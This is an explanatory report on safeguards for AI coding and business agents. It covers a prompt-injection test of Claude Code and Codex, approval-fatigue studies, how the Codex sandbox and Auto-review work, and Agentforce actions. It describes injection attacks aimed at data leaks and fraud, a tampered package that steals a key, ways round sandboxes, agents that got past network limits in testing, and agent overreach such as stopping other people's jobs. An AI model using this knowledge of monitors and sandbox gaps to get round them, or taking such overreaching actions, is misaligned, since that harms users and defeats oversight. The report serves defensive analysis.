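Grading by a model adds further uncertainty, particularly about whether a user "explicitly asked" for something. In a manual session, the user may have approved the harmful action just before it ran, and the grader must not count that approval as a request. Errors that affect both modes equally would leave the ratio roughly unchanged, but errors that depend on how a session looks would distort it. People could check for such errors by grading a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

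### The Trajectory Labs test of prompt injection

Reviewing commands for obvious danger is a different problem from resisting prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, and the firm ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have led to an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for credentials.

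Anthropic reports results for Claude Code's auto mode and bypass mode, and for Codex's Auto-review and Full Access. In Auto-review, a second agent reviews actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. Full Access removes that boundary. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
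| Anthropic's latest models, bypass mode | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160, if the average covers the same three models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Full Access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

In the bypass result, the Claude models resisted almost every attack in the set without auto mode, so the zero with auto mode was only about two successes lower. The test is good evidence that these models resisted these attacks, but it provides very little evidence of how much auto mode adds. The effect was larger in Codex, where the attack success rate with Auto-review was less than a third of the rate with Full Access.

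The 720 runs are also not independent, because they consist of 72 scenarios run ten times each. Runs of the same scenario share a task and hostile text, so a model that resists the attack once will probably resist it again. If all 720 runs were independent, zero successful attacks would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. If the repeats added no information, there would be only 72 trials and the limit would be about 4%. The right limit is somewhere between the two.

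The Codex results have the same problem. The 42 successes could have come from five scenarios that worked nearly every time, which would suggest a few specific weaknesses, or from 42 scenarios that each worked once, which would suggest a general weakness.

Two features of the design count in Anthropic's favour. Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from Anthropic, so the company could not tune its defences to them. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so all the models in the comparison faced them for the first time. But a fixed set of attacks does not show how well the defences would work against real attackers, who can study the current system and adapt to it.

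Anthropic notes that both products used the same browser connection, which Trajectory Labs had built as a thin layer over ordinary Chrome functions. The test therefore left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions, and Anthropic says the results measure the underlying model more than a complete deployment. This matters for the comparison because the OpenAI models did worse on browser tasks.

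The comparison may also be out of date. Trajectory Labs used the latest public releases as of 17 July 2026, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Anthropic acknowledges that the update could change the results. The comparison is now several months old, so a company choosing between the products should not treat 0% and 5.83% as current scores.

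OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. It published its own account of Auto-review in April, before the test. In it, Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads to outside addresses. The figure was 90.2% across all categories, which also included destructive deletions and data tampering, although they considered most of the missed cases not serious enough to block. The reviewer caught 90.3% of harmful actions by an overeager agent with no attacker involved. These results don't contradict Trajectory Labs' findings, because OpenAI scored the reviewer on its own test cases, while Trajectory Labs measured whether an attack got through the whole system.

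The OpenAI researchers say that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, which worries him more than accidental damage. For now, he prefers to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

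### Other evidence of approval fatigue

A survey from outside the two companies also found that developers approve actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, 79% of whom used Claude Code among other tools. Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%.

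The share of developers who often approved actions without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Yet an attacker needs network access to send stolen data out.

Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey cannot show whether hearing about incidents makes people careless, but it gives little support to the idea that a company can solve the problem by warning its developers.

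The answers are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general. The researchers recruited largely through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants said they considered an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Their scrutiny also depended on trust and time pressure. The researchers therefore warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and that software should not treat them as a stable preference. Claude Code's "don't ask again" option comes close to treating them that way.

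People may also misjudge how attentive they are. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a hidden defect and sometimes visibly failed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. The experiment tested finished code, so it bears on permission prompts only indirectly. But a dangerous prompt usually looks like any other, much as code with a hidden defect looks correct. In separate interviews, some of 12 regular AI users said they approved commands without examining them.

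### Whether better prompts would help

Part of the problem is how little the prompt shows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of permission designs, finds that most approval prompts in commercial products display a raw command on a single line. Users have more information when they approve a file edit, which comes with a view of the changes, or a plan, which is written in ordinary language. This could be another reason people reject plans much more often than commands.

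*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval for everything. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a Python setup script does not show the code inside the script. Because the study only covers cases where damage was reported, it cannot establish how often automatic approval causes damage. It does suggest that careful reading would not prevent some bad approvals, because some prompts don't show how a command will affect the user's files.

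*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest independent comparison of human and automated review. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks and included buying an airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet. Each prompt described the action in plain language.

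In Yan's study, participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. They saw only 18 prompts, could understand all of them, and had good reason to refuse more than a third. The actions were also everyday ones, whereas Anthropic's were dangerous commands, so the two rates don't measure the same skill. Still, the result suggests that people can review much better than they did in Anthropic's experiment when the requests are few and clear.

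A second group had help from a model, which let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the participant. The model picked out all seven cases of overreach, but participants blocked only 53.9% of them. Claude Code's auto mode avoids this weakness because it normally returns a blocked action to the agent instead of asking the user. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and did worst, about 20 percentage points below the people who were asked to approve each action individually. They set 81% of their rules to "ask", then approved most of the overreach when prompted.

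Yan used a simulation and groups of only 34 to 44 people. Yan also cites a benchmark on which automated permission systems missed some risky actions when the requests were deliberately ambiguous. Even so, the second group's result is a problem for any company that plans to let a model handle routine actions and leave the risky ones to people. Participants in that group saw few prompts, most of them for actions they should have refused, and still approved nearly half of the overreaching actions. Fewer prompts may relieve fatigue, but the person also needs to know what the task authorised and what the action would change. For a database deletion, the prompt would need to name the database and show whether it is in production and whether a backup exists.

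## OpenAI Codex: limiting commands with a sandbox

Codex runs most commands without approval because the operating system limits what they can do. By default, a command can change files only in the project folder and temporary folders, and it cannot use the internet. A person or a reviewing model decides only when the agent requests access beyond those limits. Codex therefore depends more on its sandbox than Claude Code does, and people see fewer prompts that they might approve out of habit.

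### What a command can reach, and when Codex asks

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings. The sandbox mode limits what commands can do, and the approval policy determines when Codex has to stop and ask for approval.

| Sandbox mode | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Commands can read files but not change them | Off |
| `workspace-write` | Commands can read almost anywhere and write in the workspace | Off unless the user turns it on |
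| `danger-full-access` | No sandbox limits | On |

The workspace is the folder where the user started Codex, plus temporary folders such as `/tmp`. Like Claude Code, Codex has protected paths. Git's internal folder and the `.codex` and `.agents` folders stay read-only even inside the workspace. Codex recommends `workspace-write` for folders under version control and `read-only` for others.

The default approval policy, `on-request`, lets Codex work freely inside the sandbox and ask when it needs more access, for example to edit a file elsewhere or download something. Under `never`, Codex doesn't ask and has to work within the sandbox's limits. A more detailed policy lets users keep some kinds of prompts and automatically reject other requests.

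OpenAI defines Full Access as `danger-full-access` combined with `never`, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts. A developer who is tired of prompts can turn them off much more safely by choosing `never` and keeping the sandbox.

OpenAI's documentation from May 2026 also lists a stricter policy, `untrusted`, under which Codex asked for approval before running any command that could change something, even inside the sandbox. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that OpenAI removed this policy in August and that Codex now won't start a session that uses it. Users can instead add rules for specific commands, for example to require approval for every Git commit.

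### What Auto-review checks

Approval requests go to the user by default. With Auto-review turned on, eligible requests go to a second agent instead. OpenAI argues that agents cannot be productive if they stop every few minutes for someone to authorise a routine web request.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a command that can run inside the sandbox runs without review. Because the sandbox allows deletions in the project folder, an agent could delete unsaved work there without triggering a review. Claude Code's auto mode reviews more of these commands.

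Auto-review looks for attempts to leak private data, find credentials, weaken security permanently or destroy data. OpenAI says that low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them, while high-risk actions also need enough authorisation from the user. The policy blocks critical-risk actions. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

Full Access removes both the sandbox and the review, so Auto-review may not explain the whole difference between the two settings in the Trajectory Labs test.

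Codex always requires approval for a connected tool's action if the action is labelled as destructive. This protection depends on the tool's developer labelling the action correctly.

OpenAI uses Auto-review internally and permits only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandbox modes, which rules out Full Access. Its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The configuration also lets Codex write throughout the user's development folder, so an agent working on one project could change files in another.

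### How the operating system enforces the limits

To open a file or a network connection, a program must send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel carries out the request or refuses it. Codex has the operating system start each command with reduced permissions, and the kernel refuses any request that exceeds them. The model has no role in this check, so an injected instruction cannot change the result, even if the model follows it. The same restrictions apply to every program the command starts, as they do in Claude Code's sandbox.

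The mechanism depends on the operating system:

- **macOS:** Codex uses Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox.
- **Linux:** Codex uses bubblewrap, which gives a program a restricted view of the computer, and seccomp, which filters its system calls.
- **Windows:** Codex uses the Linux sandbox inside Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, or a native sandbox whose stronger version combines low-privilege accounts with firewall rules. The weaker version isolates the network less well.

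A sandbox also needs a safe default for access it cannot evaluate. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* reports that Codex's Linux and Windows sandboxes used to allow access to some locations they could not evaluate. Since version 0.150.0, they have blocked this access, as the macOS sandbox already did.

Codex's sandbox may not work inside a container, because the container can block features the sandbox needs. OpenAI suggests using the container as the boundary and turning off Codex's sandbox inside it. A malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials, so OpenAI recommends this only for trusted repositories.

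### Example: a test that reads a private key

Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix a bug, and Codex runs the project's tests, which use a package that an attacker has tampered with. The package writes a results file in the project, tries to read a private key in the developer's home directory, and tries to send the key to an unapproved server.

| Attempt | Default `workspace-write` | Custom profile that restricts reading |
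|---|---|---|
| Write the results file | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Read the key | Succeeds | Fails |
| Contact the server | Fails | Fails |

The default sandbox blocks the connection but still lets the package read the key, because commands can "read files almost anywhere", as OpenAI puts it. The package could print the key, and Codex would then send it to the model with the rest of the test output. The package could also copy the key into a project file that the developer later publishes. If someone approves running the tests outside the sandbox to give them network access, the package can send the key directly.

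The developer needs a permission profile to stop the read, a feature that was still in beta in July 2026. OpenAI's *Permissions* includes a profile that denies access to the whole disk except the project and the system files that common tools need. A profile can also deny access to particular files inside the project, such as the `.env` files where many projects keep passwords.

A developer can easily set up a profile that has no effect. If an older `sandbox_mode` setting remains in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex normally uses that setting and ignores the profile. The developer may then think the key is protected when every command can still read it. The developer can check this by using Codex's sandbox test command to try to read a harmless file outside the project.

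### Local and hosted defaults

Codex cloud, the hosted version, runs in containers that OpenAI manages and has no access to the developer's computer. During setup, the container can use the network to install the packages the project lists, and it can use any secrets the user has configured. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

In the example, the tampered package could still run in the cloud, but the cloud environment would not contain the key stored in the developer's home directory. The secrets available during setup would still need protection, because installing a package can run its code.

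The table compares the two versions of Codex with Claude Code's default auto mode.

| | Codex on a developer's machine | Codex cloud | Claude Code in the terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where commands run** | In a sandbox on the machine | In a container managed by OpenAI | On the machine, with an optional sandbox |
| **Default file access** | Reads almost anywhere, writes in the workspace | Files in the container | Edits in the project. The shell can also read files elsewhere |
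| **Default network access** | Off for commands | Off after setup | Available, with review of most requests |
| **Who approves more access** | The user, or Auto-review if turned on | The user, who can enable internet access for the environment | A second model, and the user after repeated blocks |

Codex's local default gives better protection against a hidden upload, because commands have no network access unless someone grants it. Neither local default keeps the shell away from all the private files on the machine.

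### How exceptions widen the boundary

Many programming tasks need something that the default sandbox blocks, such as a package from the internet for a new feature or a database password for a test. Each exception gives the agent, and any malicious code it runs, another way to cause harm.

In the older sandbox settings, turning on network access gives commands unrestricted access unless the user also enables a proxy that enforces a list of approved sites. Even then, commands can send data to any site on the list. OpenAI notes that these rules do not determine whether an approved site is trustworthy. A site where anyone can host code may be necessary for downloads, but an attacker can have an account there too.

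Access to local services can also undermine the sandbox. A command that can control Docker, a program that runs containers, may be able to start a container with access to files that the sandbox protects. A database password poses a similar risk because the sandbox can limit which server a command contacts but not what the password permits on that server.

App connectors and browser tools, like MCP tools, are outside the sandbox. They have their own controls. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example of running an MCP server in the same sandbox, which helps when the server runs on the user's machine.

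Codex's web search works even when commands have no network access. By default, it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection, but users should still treat the results as untrusted.

A command that stays within the sandbox's limits can still cause harm later. For example, it may edit a build script in the project, which the developer may then run with full access. The sandbox no longer applies at that point, so developers still need to review changes to files that other programs will run.

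A sandbox can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents got past network limits during internal testing.

### Research on finer limits

A fixed sandbox gives every command in a session much the same access, even though one command may need a file that another has no reason to open. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tests a system that decides on individual system calls. The system pauses calls before the kernel carries them out. Preset rules approve the routine ones, and a model judges whether the access requested by the rest is safe and needed for the task.

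When AgentBouncer blocks a call, the program gets an ordinary permission error and can often continue. In one test, a malicious tool checked a code change as it was supposed to, but also tried to delete a system file. AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, and the agent finished its task.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 attack goals with four delivery methods, including injected instructions and tampered repositories, to make 340 attacks. Of these, 99.41% succeeded without protection and 10.59% succeeded with AgentBouncer. On the same kind of programming tasks without an attack, the agent solved 72.94% with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it, so the protection did not noticeably reduce the agent's usefulness.

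AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task. The delay is large, since tasks otherwise took about a minute, but the cost is low because the model made only about eight of the roughly 28,000 decisions in an average task. The rest followed from preset rules and earlier decisions.

Without the model, the preset rules stopped every attack, but the agent solved only 8.24% of the tasks. The rules blocked changes to the project itself, which Codex's default allows, so this result does not show that ordinary sandboxes are too strict for programming. Joos and Pradel also did not compare AgentBouncer with a sandbox like Codex's, so their study does not show how much protection it would add to one. Many of the attacks involved changing system files or contacting outside servers, and Codex's default would probably have stopped a good share of them.

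*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) does make a comparison of this kind. Its macOS prototype, ZTAC, passes every request from the agent to a separate program, which identifies the exact file, program or server the request would affect before deciding whether to allow it. This matters because a harmless-looking file name can point to a protected file.

Commey ran 74 scripted attacks. A list of approved tools combined with a sandbox modelled on those in current products failed to stop 56 of them. ZTAC, a much stricter system, failed to stop two and held 14 for a person to review. The two attacks that got past ZTAC both hid a secret in traffic to an approved server, so even ZTAC could not make an approved destination safe.

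The 56 failures are not a failure rate for Codex. Commey assumed that the attacker already had complete control of the agent, and 21 of the attacks targeted the agent's own process, its approvals or its messages to the separate program. The simpler setup had no defence against these. Excluding those 21, it failed to stop 35 of 53 attacks, still far more than ZTAC's two. The suite also included recreations of ten publicly disclosed flaws in products such as Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. The simpler setup stopped four of them, while ZTAC blocked seven and held the other three for review.

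ZTAC added between 8.5 and 18.4 milliseconds to each program that Commey measured, which a developer would hardly notice. Its restrictions were a bigger drawback. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 individual operations, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven longer workflows. A developer would have to change how the work is done or loosen the limits to finish the other three.

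## Company-wide adoption: who reviews the agents' work

When an agent works for hours without asking permission, people mostly check the finished result, which for a coding agent is usually a pull request. Reviewing a pull request has an advantage over approving single commands because the reviewer sees the whole change and can refuse to merge it. But the company needs enough people to read what its agents produce, and the review covers only what ends up in the code.

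### How widely companies use agents

Large companies are adopting agents faster than smaller ones. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, and 31% said it was scaling coding agents. At smaller companies, the share scaling AI agents stayed at 22%. The survey counted as agents only systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. The figures are based on respondents' descriptions of their employers, not on measurements of use.

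Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with coding agents. A company that builds its own software has to review and maintain code that a supplier would otherwise have looked after.

Individual developers report much heavier use. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents daily at work. The gap between that figure and McKinsey's doesn't measure unsanctioned use, since the two surveys had different respondents and questions.

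Employers can also lose track of who uses AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where 113 developers had no logged use of either of its two main AI tools. Of these, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made, so the logs for the main tools missed some AI use. The 36 are not a count of unsanctioned use, because some may have used approved tools that the company did not log, including agents it had built itself.

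### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer emailed the engineering staff a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company gave He and colleagues its records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026, and took no part in the analysis. Its developers mainly used the AI code editor Cursor and, later, Claude Code.

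The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of the company's pull requests carried its AI label.

Output might have risen somewhat without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change in their coworkers' output over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The main estimate was that AI tools multiplied a given developer's output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. A less strict version of the analysis estimated a factor of 1.99 after nine months with the tools.

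The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Two methods that compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

A public target also gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests they didn't. Nobody measured how useful the extra code was.

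He and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound, or "upper envelope", rather than an industry average because conditions at this company were unusually good. It was young, enthusiastic about AI, and didn't cap spending on the tools. Spending on Claude Code alone reached an average of $856 per developer per month. The company also had many new repositories, and adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A company with mostly old code should expect a smaller gain. The upper bound applies only to productivity, so code review could deteriorate more at another company, even one whose output rose less.

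### More approvals, fewer comments

Pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, and the company moved much of the review work to automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Any human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **A written comment from a human reviewer** | 39% | 21% |
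| **Human approval without a comment** | About 50% | About 50% |
| **An automated AI review** | About 19% | About 84% |

If the percentages and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, especially of a small change, and the records do not include how long anyone spent. The high approval rate for permission prompts is ambiguous for the same reason. Still, the most likely explanation is that reviewers read less closely as their load doubled.

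The slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge and at least 73 hours in 2026, so careful review did not get faster. Overall delays eased because the company sent a smaller share of its code through this kind of review. Late in the study period, it began to let some pull requests through with an AI review and automatic approval.

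### What flat revert rates leave out

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They should have become more common if weaker review had let through many more obvious faults. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say they "cannot rule out quality costs".

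That caution is justified, because a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. Agents make repairs easier, so a team may now repair changes that it would once have reverted. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, but only 1.4 times as many reverts. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

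They checked whether AI-made pull requests led to more repairs. After submitting one, developers did more work overall, but fixes did not rise disproportionately. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check counted only fixes by the same author in the same repository within two weeks. It would miss a fault that a colleague repaired or that surfaced a month later.

Security faults are especially likely to go unnoticed, because vulnerable code can work perfectly for ordinary users until an attacker finds the fault. Sun and colleagues tested whether agents copy such faults from existing code. They used 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, in which agents had to write a missing piece of code where a known memory fault had once occurred. The tasks in each pair were identical, except that similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one than in the other. The share of secure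 solutions was 35.4% lower on average when that code was less secure.

The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the problem is not confined to older models. Instructions to be careful about security reduced the copying but did not stop it. In a separate test, where agents wrote new web applications in a repository that already contained insecure ones, the reduction was only 3.4%. The effect seems to depend heavily on the kind of work. Sun and colleagues did not test human programmers, who also copy code from their surroundings. They also chose places where a fault was likely, so their results do not show how often vulnerabilities occur in everyday work.

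Agents also introduce security weaknesses in real projects. Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, identified 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 submitted by agents. Even among these, they found recurring weaknesses such as injection flaws and path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

### How well automated reviewers find bugs

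Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code that the agents had just written, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A model can therefore catch mistakes in its own code in a separate review, which supports the company's decision to automate some of the work.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University tested automated review on bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and asked an agent to review that change without telling it that the change contained a bug. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its five most serious findings in 71.9% of 1,000 open-source cases.

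Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and the agent found 79.6% of those. The other half came to light only after the merge, and the agent found 64.2% of them. These results are a good argument for using both human and automated reviewers, since the agent found many bugs that people had missed but overlooked about a fifth of the ones they had caught.

Three things make the 71.9% too optimistic for a typical company:

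- On code from private company repositories, performance was up to 25.5% lower, partly because more of the bugs depended on knowledge of the wider project.
- Agents did worse on large changes, and AI-made pull requests at He and colleagues' company were larger than others.
- The score counts the bugs an agent finds but not its false alarms, which take up reviewers' time.

The models are improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found 47.7% of the same bugs. The data from He and colleagues end in April, so the models taking over the company's reviews were probably closer to that level.

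*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports a lower figure. The strongest of nine review agents detected only about a third of known defects. The two benchmarks use different bugs and agents, so neither predicts how a particular company's reviewer will perform. A company can find out by testing its reviewer on its own past bugs, as Yang and colleagues recommend.

Combining human and automated reviewers may also help less than the results of each alone suggest. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

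### More code than releases

Human review also limits how much of the new code reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compares each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. It measures commits (saved sets of changes) and releases (packaged versions of the software). The increases in the table are cumulative.

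| Tools adopted | More commits | More releases |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | About 40% | About 10% |
| Plus agents that work alongside the developer | About 140% | About 30% |
| Plus agents that work on their own | About 180% | Not estimated |

The 180% and 30% figures, which people often compare, cover different tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT summary of the research, that the economists did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because these agents cannot release software directly. The fair comparison is 140% with 30%, which is still a large gap.

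The economists attribute the gap to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that work. At this elasticity, if code and human effort have equal weight at one stage and human effort stays the same, doubling the code would raise output by about 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%.

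The study by He and colleagues measured pull requests, which come before releases, so a company that doubles its pull requests may not double what its customers receive. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps appeared in the main app stores but that total use of new apps did not rise. Their data leave out most software that companies build for internal use, and the researchers could judge quality only indirectly.

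Human review is one of the few points at which someone can stop bad code, but it can look like a bottleneck to a manager who wants more releases. The company in He and colleagues' study eased that bottleneck partly by letting more code through without a person looking at it.

### How four companies use their agents

Anthropic has published accounts of customers that run Claude Code in auto mode. It selected these customers to promote the product, and the accounts give no error rates, so they are useful mainly as descriptions of how companies organise the work.

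At Adobe, the team that maintains pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries uses agents to build and check the pages. Engineers then receive finished pull requests to review, according to Anthropic.

Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight. They study errors in the driving software, propose changes and run experiments, using an evaluation score to measure progress. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), engineer Kai Zhou describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. A score suits this kind of work, but the agent can improve only what the score measures, so the morning reviewer still has to look for problems the score leaves out.

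Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, uses Claude Code in every department, with auto mode as the default. The tool connects to Salesforce, the customer-support system Zendesk and the data platform Snowflake. Garner's engineering agents follow a standard process and stop to ask a person only when they need information they can't find.

Staff at these companies still check some actions individually. Zhou approves each code review that Claude Code writes for him before it goes to colleagues. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. At the payroll company Gusto, Chad Kunsman switches out of auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each tool call himself. All three want to approve actions that others will see or that would be hard to undo before the agent takes them.

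### Harm that happens before the review

A pull request doesn't show which files the agent read, where it sent data or what it did to other systems. The three actions that auto mode blocked at Anthropic (publishing an internal report, stopping other people's training jobs and taking full control of a cloud account) would have taken effect before anyone opened a pull request.

| Harm | Can a reviewer of the pull request stop it? | What can stop or limit it earlier |
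|---|---|---|
| **A vulnerability in the new code** | Yes, if the reviewer recognises it | Tests and security scans |
| **Private data sent to an outside address** | No | Network limits, and no access to data the task doesn't need |
| **A deleted production database** | No | Credentials that cannot delete it, and backups out of the agent's reach |
| **A message to a customer or colleague** | No | Approval before sending |
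| **Excessive access rights in a cloud account** | Only if the company manages those rights through reviewed code | A limit on which rights the agent's account can grant |

Reviewing results works well for code because a proposed change normally has no effect on customers until someone merges it. Most business software has no such stage. When a Garner Health employee has an agent update a customer record in Salesforce, the change takes effect immediately.

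## Salesforce Agentforce: customer records and business actions

Unlike a coding agent, an Agentforce agent normally has no shell. It works through actions set up in advance, which can query records, run workflows or Salesforce code, and call connected services. A company can therefore list everything its agent can do, which is impossible for an agent that writes its own commands. But which records the agent can open depends mostly on the running user, the identity whose permissions the agent has.

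Agentforce Vibes is Salesforce's development environment for programmers who build on its platform. Version 2.0 lets them choose between Claude Code and OpenAI's agents, according to RecentlyHeard's *Salesforce Launches Headless 360 To Turn Its Entire Platform Into Infrastructure*. Those agents normally come with a shell, so a company should assume that Vibes needs the same controls as any other coding agent, even though it shares the Agentforce name with the customer-service product.

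### From a customer's message to an action

Administrators divide an agent's work among subagents, which Salesforce called topics until it began renaming them in April 2026. Each subagent covers one kind of request, such as orders or passwords, and has its own instructions and actions.

Salesforce's *Legacy Guide*, which covers the older version of the building tool, uses the example of a customer who ordered a red sweater yesterday and needs to change the delivery address. In the current version, which Salesforce's *The Agentforce Guide to Context Engineering* describes, her message would go through roughly these steps:

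1. Agentforce compares the message with the names and descriptions of the subagents and picks the one for orders.
2. It runs any actions that the administrators' script requires at this point, such as checking whether the customer has logged in.
3. It sends the model the subagent's instructions, the available actions and the conversation so far. The request passes through the Trust Layer, a set of controls between Salesforce and the model.
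4. The model answers, asks the customer a question or requests an action. Here it asks for the order number, then requests the action that retrieves the order.
5. Agentforce runs the action and returns the result. The model then requests the address change, and the loop continues until it has an answer for the customer.
6. Before the answer goes out, Agentforce checks that it rests on information from the actions or instructions and stays within the subagent's scope.

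The last check can stop a false statement, but it runs after the agent has changed the address, so it can't prevent a change to the wrong order.

An action can be a flow (an automation that an administrator assembles on screen), code in Apex (Salesforce's programming language), a prompt template, a predictive model or a request to an outside system. Its design affects how much data it exposes. For example, an action that finds one order by its number exposes far less than one that searches every account.

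### Instructions, filters and the handover to a person

Administrators write instructions in ordinary language, and the model may misread or ignore them. Salesforce says instructions do not replace coded business rules. In its example of a refund action, the code rejects refunds for orders more than 30 days old, so a customer can't talk the agent into an exception.

Administrators can also use filters, which hide a subagent or an action until a condition is met. For example, a company can hide the refund action until the customer has proved their identity. The model cannot choose an action that is missing from its list, so the filter still works when the model misinterprets the conversation.

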